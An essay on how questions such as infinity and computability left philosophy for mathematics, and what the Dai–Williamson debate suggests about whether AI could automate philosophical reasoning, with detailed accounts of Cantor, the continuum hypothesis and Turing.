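# What the history of disciplines splitting from philosophy implies for automating philosophy

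## Why the history of philosophy bears on what AI will be able to do

Philosophy is the study of very general questions: what exists, what people can know, how they ought to reason and how they ought to live. Other disciplines now answer many questions that philosophers once debated. Mathematicians compare the sizes of infinite collections, computer scientists prove that no mechanical procedure can solve certain problems, and statisticians and economists work with exact theories of chance and choice. Questions about consciousness and ethics have largely remained part of philosophy. Metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how philosophical reasoning works, used to interest hardly anyone outside philosophy departments, but artificial intelligence has made it practically relevant.

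AI systems may advance science and technology much faster than they advance philosophy. People would then have great technical power without good answers about what is valuable, which beings have minds that matter, and which choices are rational. Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for early work in cryptography, has raised this worry for years on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. In one exchange there, he imagined an AI that really tries to serve its user while events move very fast. It has to decide which alliances to join, how to bargain, whether to modify itself, how to treat other AI systems, and whether to grant a request that may go against the user's real values. Asking the user is not much help, since the user may be no better at philosophy than the AI. The AI also can't reliably predict what the user would conclude after thinking for a very long time, so a great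 deal could go wrong even if no one means harm.

In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai (2023) recounts how he came to metaphilosophy by asking where each field he admired came from. He began with science, moved to the philosophy of science, and found what looked like an elegant answer in probability theory. Probability seemed to rest on decision theory, the study of rational choice, which, he wrote, "seems to come from philosophers trying to do philosophy". He found almost nobody else working on that last step. He described four unnamed people he knew. One expected to leave the philosophical questions to uploads (human minds copied onto computers), and another thought that making AI philosophically competent would not be very hard. The other two gave the problem some weight but spent their time elsewhere. A reader replied that regulation and AI safety were more urgent, and that people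 reason badly in long abstract chains without regular contact with reality.

How seriously to take Dai's worry depends on how far philosophy would fall behind, which we can't observe directly in advance. But there is a long record of questions that people had no method for answering until they acquired one, and it is some evidence of what kind of thinking that required.

### The leftover view

Bertrand Russell gave the best-known account of that record in *The Value of Philosophy* (1912), the last chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy*. He conceded that a candid philosopher cannot list established results as a mathematician or a mineralogist can. Part of his explanation was that a subject stops being called philosophy as soon as definite knowledge about it becomes possible. The study of the heavens became astronomy, and the study of the human mind became psychology. Questions that have no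 definite answer at present remain "to form the residue which is called philosophy". This is the leftover view, which holds that philosophy is the set of questions for which nobody has yet found an agreed method. An agreed method is an explicit procedure, such as proof, calculation or experiment, that competent people accept as settling the matter.

Russell thought this was only part of the truth, though people who quote the passage tend to stop before he says so. He went on to say that, as far as anyone can tell, people will never answer many of the deepest questions unless the human mind acquires "powers" of a very different kind. His examples were whether the universe has a plan or purpose, whether consciousness is a permanent part of it, and whether good and evil matter to the universe or only to people. Two of the three concern consciousness and value, which are still the standard examples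 of questions that have not left philosophy. Russell was writing in 1912 about the human mind, but his condition now also raises the question of whether AI could have such powers.

J. L. Austin, an Oxford philosopher of language, suggested that philosophy is like an "initial central sun, seminal and tumultuous", which from time to time throws off a piece of itself to become a science, "a planet, cool and well regulated". The comparison comes near the end of *Ifs and Cans* (1956), which mostly examines in detail what people mean when they say that somebody could have done otherwise. Austin wondered whether such work belonged to philosophy or to grammar. Mathematics had split off from philosophy, he wrote, then physics, and in the previous hundred years mathematical logic, so slowly that hardly anyone noticed. He thought a science of language might come next, and said that the only way to get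 rid of a part of philosophy is "by kicking it upstairs".

Russell described where questions go once definite knowledge is possible, and Austin added who does the work, crediting mathematical logic to the "joint labours of philosophers and mathematicians". If he was right, some of the reasoning that turned a philosophical question into a scientific one was itself philosophy. His forecast about language has partly come true. Timothy Williamson, in *Is Philosophy a Science?*, a lecture in the Royal Institute of Philosophy's 2025–26 series, pointed out that linguists took one of their main frameworks for studying meaning, possible-worlds semantics, from philosophers such as Saul Kripke and David Lewis. This framework explains what a sentence means by the possible situations in which it would be true. Philosophers of language still often work on the same questions as linguists, and Williamson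 sees no need to decide which discipline those questions belong to, so the split is less complete than Austin's picture of a planet breaking away suggests.

On LessWrong, Michael Dickens arrived at much the same definition as Russell, that philosophy is roughly what remains after every problem that people can study formally with known methods has moved to its own field. Dai agreed in substance, but thought a question leaves philosophy once people have workable methods that they understand explicitly, even if those methods aren't a formal system. Dai's version fits the historical record better, because experimental biology has such methods and nobody has reduced it to axioms.

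Dickens also concluded that philosophy is exceptionally difficult almost by definition. That is correct but less informative than it seems, because it reflects a selection effect in which solved problems stop counting as philosophy. Similarly, a hospital that sends patients home as soon as they recover will always be full of sick people, however many its doctors cure. If an AI found a method that settled a dispute in ethics to everyone's satisfaction, then on the leftover view that dispute would no longer be philosophy, and what remained would look as intractable as ever. It would be more useful to know how people find a method when they don't yet have one, and whether an AI that is good at science could do the same, but we can't learn either from the definition.

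Part of what happened when physics "left" philosophy is that universities changed their labels, which proves very little about reasoning. The word "philosophy" once covered most of organised learning. Newton titled his great work on mechanics "the mathematical principles of natural philosophy", and Williamson notes that "natural philosophy" was the ordinary name for physics in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. According to Lander University's teaching notes on Russell's chapter, many universities still divided their curriculum mainly into natural and moral philosophy at the beginning of the twentieth century. Russell's own first example, astronomy, is weak because astronomers were calculating the positions of planets in antiquity, many centuries before anyone thought of their subject as separate from philosophy. A convincing case needs a particular question that people argued over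 without an agreed method, and an identifiable step after which they had one.

### Two positions and what each predicts

Dai wrote in June 2023 that we understand how science works much better than how philosophy works, and that the methods people use in the two also look different, at least on the surface. He therefore thought it would be "suspicious" if the same AI techniques happened to work equally well for both. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026), a LessWrong post, quotes his remark at length.

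A commenter on the post argues that we have formalised mathematics and science, though far from perfectly, and have nothing even remotely similar for philosophy. Logic and set theory state exactly what counts as a mathematical proof. Solomonoff induction is an idealised recipe for scientific prediction. It considers every computer program that could have produced the observations so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and predicts by weighted vote, though no real computer can carry it out in full. The commenter thinks our better grasp of mathematics and science also explains why people make faster progress in those fields and find it easier to make AI good at them.

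Williamson, who held Oxford's chair of logic for 23 years, takes the opposite side. His argument depends on an ambiguity in the word "science". It can mean natural science, with its controlled experiments, instruments and measurements, or, more broadly, any systematic, critical inquiry based on evidence. Mathematics is not a natural science, since mathematicians mostly think, draw diagrams and talk, yet it may be the most rigorous discipline there is. Scholarly history is also a science only in the broad sense. Williamson once told a strict believer in natural science that to learn what happened at the Battle of Gettysburg, one would ask a historian, not a physicist. The man replied that history was not really a source of knowledge, but he had more trouble dismissing mathematics.

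Williamson considers philosophy a science in the broad sense, whose evidence includes logical proof, common-sense knowledge, real and imagined cases, and whatever philosophers can learn from other fields. In Filosofisk supplement's *An Interview with Timothy Williamson*, he called it "a very old science" that is still very immature, and placed it much closer to theoretical physics than to experimental physics. He allows for differences of emphasis, since philosophers rely more than other theorists on elaborate thought experiments and on very general arguments in ordinary language. But he rejects exceptionalism, the view that philosophy differs from the sciences more deeply than the sciences differ from one another. In his lecture he called this view "a somewhat narcissistic delusion", and he meant to include philosophers who think their subject exceptionally bad as well as those who think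 it exceptionally good.

The 2026 post draws a conclusion about AI, which the lecture and the interview don't discuss. If philosophical methods overlap heavily with scientific ones, an AI that can use scientific methods should also be able to use philosophical ones. And if philosophy advances through the small contributions of thousands of researchers, as Williamson believes, many copies of an AI could work on its subproblems in parallel, just as they could in chemistry. The post's author wanted to get this argument into circulation, but thinks Dai is more likely to be right.

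If Dai is right, AI should become strong first in fields whose methods people can state, and philosophy should lag far behind, perhaps until someone understands philosophical thinking well enough to teach or check it. Williamson's anti-exceptionalism implies a weaker prediction than the post suggests. He holds that philosophy differs from the sciences no more than they differ from one another, and they differ a good deal. An AI could excel at pure mathematics and remain mediocre at archival history or at running a laboratory. Anti-exceptionalism is therefore compatible with philosophy lagging behind mathematics, but it would be in doubt if philosophy lagged behind all the other sciences by more than the gaps between them.

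The two positions also imply different things about the past. On Williamson's view, the steps that took questions out of philosophy should look like ordinary theoretical science, in which somebody proposes a definition or a model, works out what follows, and compares the result with known cases. If Dai's suspicion is right, at least some of the decisive steps should not fit that description, because the people who took them were working before there was any method to follow.

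### Formalisation, explication and what remains

Formalisation means replacing an informal question with a precisely stated one that people can settle by agreed methods. For example, two people may disagree about whether a cellar is warm because one has come in from the snow and the other from the kitchen. If they ask instead whether the air in the cellar is above 15 degrees, they can settle the question with a thermometer. A formal science, such as mathematics, logic or theoretical computer science, goes further and studies precisely defined structures by proof or calculation alone.

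Formalising a question usually involves replacing a concept. Rudolf Carnap, a leading figure of the Vienna Circle of philosophers, called this explication. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his description of the task as turning a "more or less inexact concept into an exact one". *Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Carnap, explains that he thought scientific concepts often develop in stages, from a yes-or-no word ("warm") to a comparison ("warmer than") to a number ("has a temperature of 25 degrees centigrade").

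Carnap gave four criteria for judging the new concept, each a matter of degree:

- *Exactness.* The rules for using the new concept should be clearer than the old ones. Two people who read the same thermometer have little left to argue about.
- *Similarity to the old concept.* The new concept should serve the purposes for which people wanted the old one. Things we call warm mostly do have higher temperatures. The match is imperfect, since a metal railing feels colder than a wooden bench at the same temperature, but Carnap allowed considerable differences. Biologists stopped counting whales as fish, although the everyday word had covered them.
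- *Fruitfulness.* The new concept should help people to state general laws or connect with theories that already work. Temperature appears in the laws of gases, while "warm" appears in no law of physics.
- *Simplicity.* Between candidates that do equally well on the other three, the simpler one wins.

Explication does not require symbols. Brun (2016) stresses that Carnap did not take formal methods to be a general feature of explication, even though his own examples are full of them. Nor does a concept have a single correct explication. Several can exist side by side for different purposes, and deciding which is best for a given purpose requires considerations from outside all of them. A thermometer can show that the cellar is at 16 degrees, but somebody has to judge on other grounds whether temperature was the right thing to measure.

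Peter Strawson, another Oxford philosopher, objected that to replace a concept in this way "is not to solve the typical philosophical problem, but to change the subject". Carnap answered that many such problems arise only from the vagueness of ordinary language, and that a question that disappears once people have exact terms was never a real question. The example of temperature partly supports both. Disputes about whether a room is "really" warm do look like confusions that a thermometer resolves. But a thermometer doesn't measure what it is like to feel warm, and philosophers of mind still argue about how such feelings relate to the physical world. This is a remainder, meaning the part of a question that philosophers still dispute after the rest has been formalised. Whether a particular remainder is a deep problem or just a confusion has to be decided case by case, because neither Strawson's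 objection nor Carnap's reply settles it for all of them.

### Five questions to ask of each case

Infinity, mechanical reasoning, chance, rational choice and causation have each left philosophy at least in part. Consciousness and ethics serve as the comparison, since a list made up only of departures would say nothing about why some questions stay. The same five questions apply to all seven:

1. What did people ask before there was an agreed method? The answer has to be a definite puzzle or dispute, for otherwise a change of label can pass for a discovery.
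2. What step made the question tractable? It might be a definition, a theorem, a set of axioms, an instrument or a new kind of experiment. For consciousness and ethics one has to ask which steps people have tried, and where they fell short.
3. What kind of reasoning produced that step? The disagreement between Dai and Williamson turns mainly on this. Proving a theorem from given axioms is one activity, and judging that these are the right axioms is another, and a single paper may contain both.
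4. How long did other people take to accept it? A long delay can mean that the reasoning was hard to check, or merely that the result was unwelcome, and only the details of the case will tell these apart.
5. What remained in dispute? If the remainder is small, the method captured most of what people had wanted to know. If it is large, the new science may have answered a neighbouring question and left the old one where it was.

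## Infinity: from Zeno's paradoxes to set theory

Zeno of Elea, a Greek philosopher of the fifth century BC, argued that a runner can never reach the end of a track. She must first run half the distance, then half of what is left, and so on, so she would have to finish a series of stages that has no last stage. Aristotle, our main source for this argument (the "dichotomy"), replied that the track doesn't consist of infinitely many halves. We can keep dividing it for as long as we like, but we never finish dividing it. Aristotle called this a potential infinity, as opposed to an actual one, and for about two thousand years most philosophers accepted only the potential kind.

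In the nineteenth century mathematicians, chiefly Augustin-Louis Cauchy and Karl Weierstrass, gave the runner's distances an exact sum. If the track is 1 kilometre long, she has covered 1/2 after one stage, 3/4 after two, 7/8 after three, and 1 − 1/2ⁿ after n stages. She doesn't reach 1 at any stage, but she eventually gets and stays within any positive distance of it, however small. For example, she is within a thousandth of a kilometre after ten stages, because 1/2¹⁰ is 1/1024. Mathematicians call the number that running totals approach in this way their limit, and define the sum of an infinite series as that limit. So 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … is exactly 1, and nobody has to perform infinitely many additions. At a steady speed her times form the same kind of series, so she arrives after a finite time.

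The terms of 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … also shrink towards zero, but the running totals eventually exceed any given number, so by this definition the series has no finite sum. One therefore has to calculate whether infinitely many shrinking lengths add up to a finite or an infinite distance.

Some philosophers think this answers a different question from Zeno's, which was how anyone can complete a series of acts that has no last act. In 1954 James Thomson imagined somebody pressing a lamp's switch after one minute, again after another half minute, again after a quarter, and so on. The times add up to two minutes, but the sequence on, off, on, off has no limit, so the mathematics doesn't determine whether the lamp is then on or off. The question left over is small, since nobody needs to settle it to calculate how things move.

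Limits also let mathematicians keep avoiding actual infinity. Carl Friedrich Gauss wrote in 1831 that the infinite was only a figure of speech, and "the sum of infinitely many terms" could indeed be shorthand for a statement about finite sums. Galileo had already described a puzzle that was harder to get rid of.

### Galileo's squares

In *Two New Sciences* (1638), Galileo compared the whole numbers with the square numbers 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. There seem to be more whole numbers, since numbers like 2, 3 and 5 are not squares. Yet every whole number has exactly one square, and every square has exactly one root, so we can pair them off (1 with 1, 2 with 4, 3 with 9) with nothing left over. Galileo concluded that "equal", "greater" and "less" apply only to finite quantities.

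*Measuring the Size of Infinite Collections of Natural Numbers* (Mancosu 2009) describes others who had drawn different conclusions. Thabit ibn Qurra, a ninth-century mathematician and philosopher, held that the even numbers are half of all numbers, because one of every two consecutive numbers is even. One infinity could thus be twice another. Emmanuel Maignan, a seventeenth-century French friar, insisted that the whole is greater than the part even among infinite collections. He wrote the non-squares in a row, put under each its square, the square of that square, and so on, and concluded that there are more squares than non-squares. Counting along the number line gives the opposite result, since squares become rarer. Maignan thought both calculations equally precise and left it to God to know how that could be.

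Bernard Bolzano, a philosopher and mathematician in Prague, came closest to the modern theory. In *Paradoxes of the Infinite* (1851), he recognised that an infinite collection can be paired off with a part of itself, but he denied that this proves they are the same size. So after a thousand years of argument, capable people still had no procedure for settling the question.

### Cantor's definition and the diagonal argument

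The paradox comes from two principles about size. The pairing principle is that two collections are equal in size exactly when their members pair off one to one. The part–whole principle is that a collection is larger than any proper part of it. Both are true of finite collections, but they contradict each other for infinite ones, since the square numbers would have to be both as numerous as the whole numbers and less numerous. Logic shows that we must give up at least one of the principles, but it doesn't determine which.

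Georg Cantor, working at the University of Halle in Germany, kept the principle that two sets are the same size if their members can be paired one to one, and gave up the principle that a whole is always larger than any of its parts. In the late 1880s he explained that the set of all whole numbers is "richer" than the set of even numbers and has "more reality", since it also contains the odd numbers, but that the two sets have the same cardinal number, his term for size. He considered both statements certain and compatible.

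If all infinite sets had turned out to be the same size, his definition would have been of little interest. But Cantor proved in 1873 that the real numbers, which are all the numbers on the number line, do not pair off with the whole numbers. In 1891 he published a much simpler proof, the diagonal argument. He used infinite sequences of two letters, but textbooks usually present it with decimals. Suppose somebody claims to have a complete list of the real numbers between 0 and 1, with one for each whole number. The list might begin like this:

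| Place in the list | 1st digit | 2nd digit | 3rd digit | 4th digit | 5th digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **5** | 1 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 3 | **3** | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | **5** | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 8 | **2** | 8 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | **1** |

Now read down the diagonal, which gives 5, 3, 5, 2, 1, and build a new number by changing every digit. Wherever the diagonal has a 5, write 4, and wherever it has anything else, write 5. The new number begins 0.45455. It differs from the first number on the list in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and from the millionth in its millionth digit. So it is nowhere on the list, and the list was not complete after all. Adding the new number doesn't help, because the same recipe then produces another. (Some numbers have two decimal forms, as 0.4999… and 0.5000… do, but a number written only with 4s and 5s has just one.)

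The argument also works without decimals, and Asperó and Schindler (2025) give the general version in *Forcing axioms and the continuum problem*. Suppose each member of a set is assigned a collection of the set's members. The members that don't belong to their own collections form another collection. If this collection were assigned to a member, that member would belong to it exactly when it did not, which is impossible. So any set has more subsets than members, and there is an endless series of ever larger infinities. Alan Turing later applied the diagonal method to the numbers a machine can compute.

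### Why pairing won

The diagonal argument shows how much follows from Cantor's definition, but it can't show that the definition is right. The logician Kurt Gödel thought there was hardly any choice of definition. Whatever "number" means for infinite sets, he argued, the number of objects in a set shouldn't change when their colours or positions change. If the members of two sets can be paired off, one could in principle alter each object in one set until it was just like its partner in the other. The sets would then be indistinguishable, so they must have had the same number of objects all along.

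Mancosu replies that Gödel's premise contains the conclusion. Rearranging a finite set never changes its count, but the dispute is over whether rearranging an infinite set can, and in some theories that have now been worked out, it does. Vieri Benci, Mauro Di Nasso and Marco Forti have developed one that keeps the part–whole principle, with sizes called numerosities.

They count in finite stages, recording how many members a set has up to 0, up to 1, up to 2, and so on. The even numbers give 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, and the odd numbers give 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3. To compare the two sets, they compare these running counts place by place. The evens are one ahead at 0, 2 and 4, and level with the odds at 1, 3 and 5. An extra mathematical object, an ultrafilter, then determines which places count. For any division of the places into two groups, it selects one group as decisive, and its selections are consistent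 with one another.

On this way of counting, there are fewer squares than whole numbers, as Galileo's readers would expect. In a simplified version from Błaszczyk's *Galileo's paradox and numerosities*, if the whole numbers have numerosity α, the numerosity of the squares is the integer part of the square root of α. Numerosities also obey all the usual laws of addition and multiplication, and adding one member always makes a set larger. With Cantor's infinite numbers, by contrast, adding one changes nothing, and the sum of two infinite numbers is the larger of them.

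So if Carnap's test of similarity to the old concept were decisive, numerosities would have a good claim to be the better explication, but they are less exact. If the ultrafilter selects the places 0, 2, 4 and so on, there is one more even number than there are odd numbers, and the total number of whole numbers is odd. If it selects the other places, the evens and odds are equally numerous and the total is even. Nothing in the old idea of size favours either choice. The standard axioms of set theory are also not enough to prove that an ultrafilter of the required kind exists. Kateřina Trlifajová has developed a simpler theory that also respects part and whole, and according to *Counting Sets with Surnatural Numbers* (2023) its results mostly agree with Benci's but differ strikingly on the size of the set of fractions. The part–whole principle evidently leaves many questions about size unsettled,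 whereas everyone who uses the pairing principle gets the same answer about which sets are equal in size.

Cantor's definition has also been more fruitful. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1984 that it was the rational choice partly because it extended ordinary arithmetic to the infinite, which Bolzano had failed to do. Mancosu answers that numerosities extend it more thoroughly. He finds more force in Kitcher's other point, that Cantor's work explained things elsewhere in mathematics. For example, algebraic numbers are those, such as √2, that solve equations with whole-number coefficients. One can pair them off with the whole numbers but can't do this with all the real numbers, so nearly every real number must be non-algebraic, like π, though mathematicians had regarded such numbers as curiosities. Mancosu allows that it may be too early to judge numerosities by this standard, and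 adds that philosophers still need to explain what makes a theory fruitful.

The history of Cantor's definition looks a good deal like theoretical science as Williamson describes it, because people accepted the definition for what they found when they worked with it. But most of that evidence arrived after Cantor had chosen. In 1873 he had no rule for deciding which of two apparently obvious principles to give up, and he described the question about the real numbers to his friend Richard Dedekind as one of "a certain theoretical interest". Dai could fairly point to that choice as the part of the work that no explicit method covers.

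### Resistance and acceptance

Cantor's correspondence with Dedekind helps explain why acceptance took so long, because it shows how quickly a willing reader could check the proof. Quanta Magazine's *The Man Who Stole Infinity* recounts that Cantor sent Dedekind his proof about the real numbers on 7 December 1873. Dedekind replied with a simpler version, and Cantor had submitted a paper by Christmas.

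The title of Cantor's paper mentioned only algebraic numbers because he wanted to get it past Leopold Kronecker, an editor of the journal, who rejected infinite collections altogether. Kronecker once told Ferdinand von Lindemann, who had proved that π is not algebraic, that the work was worthless because non-algebraic numbers didn't exist. Kronecker also disliked Dedekind, and Cantor removed every trace of Dedekind's help, although the proof about algebraic numbers was Dedekind's own. In 2025 the journalist Demian Goos found a long-lost letter from Dedekind, dated 30 November 1873, which confirms that the proof was his. Quanta Magazine calls the paper an act of plagiarism. Austin's remark about joint labours also fits this episode badly, since both people doing the work were mathematicians, though Cantor also had religious and philosophical motives.

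In 1900 David Hilbert, one of the most influential mathematicians of the time, put a question of Cantor's first on his list of problems for the new century. This recognition took 26 years, although Dedekind had absorbed Cantor's result in days, so the main obstacle was the idea of treating an infinite collection as a finished object. People's caution was partly justified, because early set theorists assumed that any well-defined collection forms a set, and Bertrand Russell showed that this leads to a contradiction. The set of all sets that are not members of themselves would be a member of itself exactly when it is not. Set theorists responded by listing explicitly which sets exist, and the standard list of axioms is now called ZFC, after Ernst Zermelo, Abraham Fraenkel and the axiom of choice.

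A few mathematicians still reject the infinite. Quanta Magazine's *What Can We Gain by Losing Infinity?* (2026) reports that ultrafinitism, long dismissed as heresy, is producing new insights in mathematics and beyond.

### The continuum hypothesis

Hilbert's first problem concerned the continuum hypothesis, Cantor's 1878 conjecture that no infinite size lies between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers. Every infinite set of real numbers would then pair off either with the whole numbers or with all the real numbers. In Cantor's series of infinite sizes, aleph-zero is the size of the whole numbers and aleph-one is the next size up, so the hypothesis is that there are aleph-one real numbers.

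Nobody can prove or refute the continuum hypothesis from ZFC, if ZFC is consistent. In 1938 Gödel described a slimmed-down universe of sets, built in stages, in which every new set is defined in terms of the stage before. He showed that the axioms and the continuum hypothesis both hold there, so no one can refute the hypothesis from the axioms. In 1963 Paul Cohen invented forcing, a technique for enlarging a universe of sets, and used it to add so many real numbers that the hypothesis failed while the axioms still held, so no one can prove it either. Asperó and Schindler point out that forcing can also make the number of real numbers aleph-two, aleph-three or even aleph-273453453667889.

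Mathematicians had thus used their agreed method to prove that it could not answer the question. How to interpret this result was partly a philosophical dispute, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Continuum Hypothesis* describes two camps. Cohen and other pluralists concluded that the question has no answer, since one may adopt either the hypothesis or its negation as an axiom. Gödel thought the axioms were merely incomplete and proposed adding large cardinal axioms, which state that extremely large infinite sets exist. These settled many other open questions over the next thirty years, but set theorists proved that the standard ones can't settle the continuum hypothesis.

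Solomon Feferman, a logician at Stanford, had another reason to doubt that the continuum hypothesis is a definite mathematical problem. The hypothesis depends on the idea of an arbitrary subset of an infinite set, which he considered too vague to determine an answer. Asperó and Schindler argue that such doubts are hard to limit to the continuum hypothesis. Even some statements about ordinary whole numbers are hard to justify without infinite sets, and a theorem about certain infinite games depends on sets much further up the hierarchy than those needed to settle the hypothesis. Someone who accepts those higher sets but thinks the hypothesis has no answer has to explain where they draw the line and why.

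People who expect an answer disagree about what it is. Hugh Woodin, a set theorist at Harvard, first built a case that the hypothesis is false and that there are aleph-two real numbers. He later came to favour an axiom called "V = Ultimate L", under which the hypothesis is true. According to Scientific American's *Dispute over Infinity Divides Mathematicians*, the axiom's supporters hope it will bring order to the infinite sets. Asperó and Schindler proved that one of two rival axioms implies the other. Both axioms make the hypothesis false, so Quanta Magazine's *How Many Numbers Exist?* (2021) described the result as strengthening the case against it. Proofs contribute a great deal to deciding between such axioms, but the decision also involves asking what virtues a theory of sets ought to have.

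The larger project of describing the whole universe of sets is also in dispute. Quanta Magazine's *Is Mathematics Mostly Chaos or Mostly Order?* (2025) reported on two newly defined kinds of infinity that challenge it. Woodin, who leads the project, is not persuaded by the new work, which two of his former doctoral students helped produce.

Joel David Hamkins, a logician at Notre Dame, believes that there are many universes of sets, all equally real. *Formalism 25* (2025) quotes his argument that the continuum hypothesis is already settled, because set theorists know in detail how it behaves across these universes. In a September 2026 talk, *How the continuum hypothesis could have been a fundamental axiom*, he claimed that if mathematicians had made certain discoveries in a slightly different order, they would have come to regard the hypothesis as a basic axiom, indispensable even for calculus.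 His example is infinitesimals, the infinitely small quantities that Newton and Leibniz used before there was an exact theory of limits. If mathematicians had made these exact first, they would have wanted to know that there is essentially only one number system containing them, and the continuum hypothesis guarantees that for the standard kind.

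## Mechanical reasoning: how "computable" got a definition

The standard axioms can't settle the continuum hypothesis. A more general question is whether any single method could settle every question, or at least every question of logic. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz hoped that one could. He designed a calculating machine, showed a version of it in London and Paris in 1673, and wanted to represent truths by numbers so that people could check arguments as they check sums. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) quotes him on how disputes would then end: "Let us calculate, without further ado, in order to see who is right." He expected this to work in metaphysics and ethics as well as in mathematics. Two years before his death, having made little progress, he wrote that he would still hope to succeed if he were younger or had talented young men to help him.

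### From Boole's algebra to Hilbert's decision problem

Leibniz lacked a notation in which a step of reasoning looks like a step of calculation. The English mathematician George Boole published one in 1847. In a slightly modernised form, letters stand for classes, and two letters side by side stand for the members of both. "All Greeks are human" becomes g = gh, because the Greeks are the same people as the Greeks who are human. "All humans are mortal" becomes h = hm. Then g = gh = g(hm) = (gh)m = gm, so all Greeks are mortal. These steps only substitute and regroup letters, so they can be carried out without knowing what the letters stand for. In 1869 William Stanley Jevons designed a "logic piano", a keyboard machine that carried out inferences of this kind for up to four terms.

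Boole's algebra can't express the difference between "for every number there is a larger one", which is true, and "there is a number larger than every number", which is false. In 1879 Gottlob Frege, a German mathematician and philosopher, worked out a logic that can express it. His rules were exact enough to check a proof line by line from the shapes of the symbols alone. But finding a proof is harder than checking one. If a mathematician searches for a year without finding a proof, there may be none, or she may have missed it.

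In 1928 David Hilbert and his collaborator Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that would remove this uncertainty by determining, in finitely many steps, whether any given formula of logic is valid, meaning true whatever its symbols stand for. This is the decision problem (in German, the *Entscheidungsproblem*). For example, "everything is either F or not F" is valid, but "something is F" is not. If a theory has finitely many axioms, "if these axioms hold, then so does this statement" can be written as a single formula. That formula is valid exactly when the statement follows from the axioms, so a decision procedure would do much of a mathematician's work.

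Heinrich Behmann, a student of Hilbert's, compared it to the philosophers' stone and imagined handing theorem-proving to "mathematical laborers". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem*, G. H. Hardy told a Cambridge audience in 1928 that he expected no such rules, and that this was fortunate because mathematicians would otherwise have nothing to do. John von Neumann also suspected that the problem had no solution, but admitted in 1927 that there was "no clue whatsoever" how to prove this.

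He was stuck because proving that no procedure exists requires an exact definition of "procedure". Such a proof has to rule out every possible procedure, including those nobody has thought of yet. Someone who finds a procedure doesn't need a definition, because people will recognise it as a procedure when they see it. Logicians had already found procedures for parts of logic. For formulas built only from "and", "or", "not" and "if", for example, one can try every combination of true and false.

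A wrong definition was also easy to find. In the 1920s logicians studied the primitive recursive functions, which one builds up from counting by fixed patterns of repetition. Addition is repeated counting, multiplication is repeated addition, raising to a power is repeated multiplication, and so on. These functions don't include everything one can calculate, though they might have seemed to. Ackermann described a function that uses later operations in this series as its input grows, so it eventually exceeds every primitive recursive function. Anyone with enough paper can still calculate it. An impossibility proof based on the primitive recursive functions would therefore have ruled out only some of the ways to calculate an answer.

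### A person calculating on paper

In 1935 Alan Turing, then in his early twenties, attended lectures in Cambridge by the mathematician Max Newman, who described a constructive process as one that a machine could carry out. Newman later recalled that this led Turing to ask what sort of machine. Turing (1936), in *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, started from people. "Computer" was at that time the name of a job, which thousands of clerks did with pencil and paper. Turing asked what such a clerk can possibly do in the course of a calculation, and gave reasons for a series of limits:

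- *The paper.* Clerks write symbols in squares, as in a child's arithmetic book. They sometimes use the second dimension of the page, but they don't need to, so a long strip of squares will do.
- *The symbols.* There are finitely many kinds. If there were infinitely many, some would differ so slightly that the clerk couldn't tell them apart. She can always use a string of symbols instead of a new one, as we do with numerals.
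- *What she sees.* She can take in only a limited number of squares at once. Turing pointed out that nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. One has to compare them digit by digit, which is already a small calculation.
- *Where she looks next.* Each new square lies within some fixed distance of one she was just looking at.
- *Her state of mind.* What she does next depends only on the symbols in view and her state of mind, and only finitely many such states matter. If there were infinitely many, some would be "arbitrarily close" and she would confuse them.

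Every calculation breaks up into steps so simple that it is hard to imagine dividing them further. In each step, the person calculating changes one symbol or shifts her attention a little, and perhaps changes her state of mind.

States of mind are the most doubtful item on this list, and Turing offered a way to do without them. The clerk can always stop, go away and forget everything, as long as she leaves a note on how to continue. Suppose she does this after every step, so that each note contains instructions for carrying out one step and writing the next note. The notes and the symbols on the paper then determine the whole calculation, regardless of her state of mind.

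A machine can do all this. It has a tape divided into squares, looks at one square at a time, and is always in one of a finite number of internal states. (It can make up for its narrower view by taking more steps.) A table lists what it does in each situation. Turing's first example prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever, and leaves every second square free for rough work:

| State | Square in view | Action | Next state |
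|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty | print 0, move right | 2 |
| 2 | empty | move right | 3 |
| 3 | empty | print 1, move right | 4 |
| 4 | empty | move right | 1 |

You can write such a table as a string of symbols, and therefore as a number. Turing's code turns this one into a 47-digit number. One machine can therefore take another machine's table as input. Turing gave the full table for a universal machine, which reads any machine's description from its tape and does what that machine would do. Modern computers follow the same principle by keeping their programs in memory.

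### What no machine can do

Some programs stop and others run forever, and it would be useful to know in advance which will happen. Suppose someone has written a program, the Tester, that takes the text of any program and an input, and always prints the correct answer, "stops" or "runs forever", in a finite time. The following steps show that the Tester cannot exist.

1. Use the Tester to build a second program, the Contrarian. Its input is the text of a program.
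2. The Contrarian uses the Tester to find out what that program would do with its own text as input.
3. If the answer is "stops", the Contrarian goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "runs for ever", it stops.
4. Now give the Contrarian its own text. If the Tester's answer is "stops", the Contrarian runs for ever. If the answer is "runs for ever", the Contrarian stops.

The Tester is wrong either way, so there is no such program. This is Cantor's diagonal argument again, with programs in place of decimals.

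Textbooks usually credit Turing with proving the halting problem unsolvable, but he did not state the result in this form. His machines were meant to run forever, printing the endless digits of numbers like π, and one that got stuck was defective. According to Petzold's *Turing and the Halting Problem* (2007), the logician Stephen Kleene reversed this in lectures from 1941 on, treating the machines that halt as the good ones. Salvador Lucas's *The origins of the halting problem* (2021) partly supports the view that Martin Davis first stated the problem, in a 1958 book. Hamkins and Nenu's *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) reaches what it calls a "nuanced conclusion".

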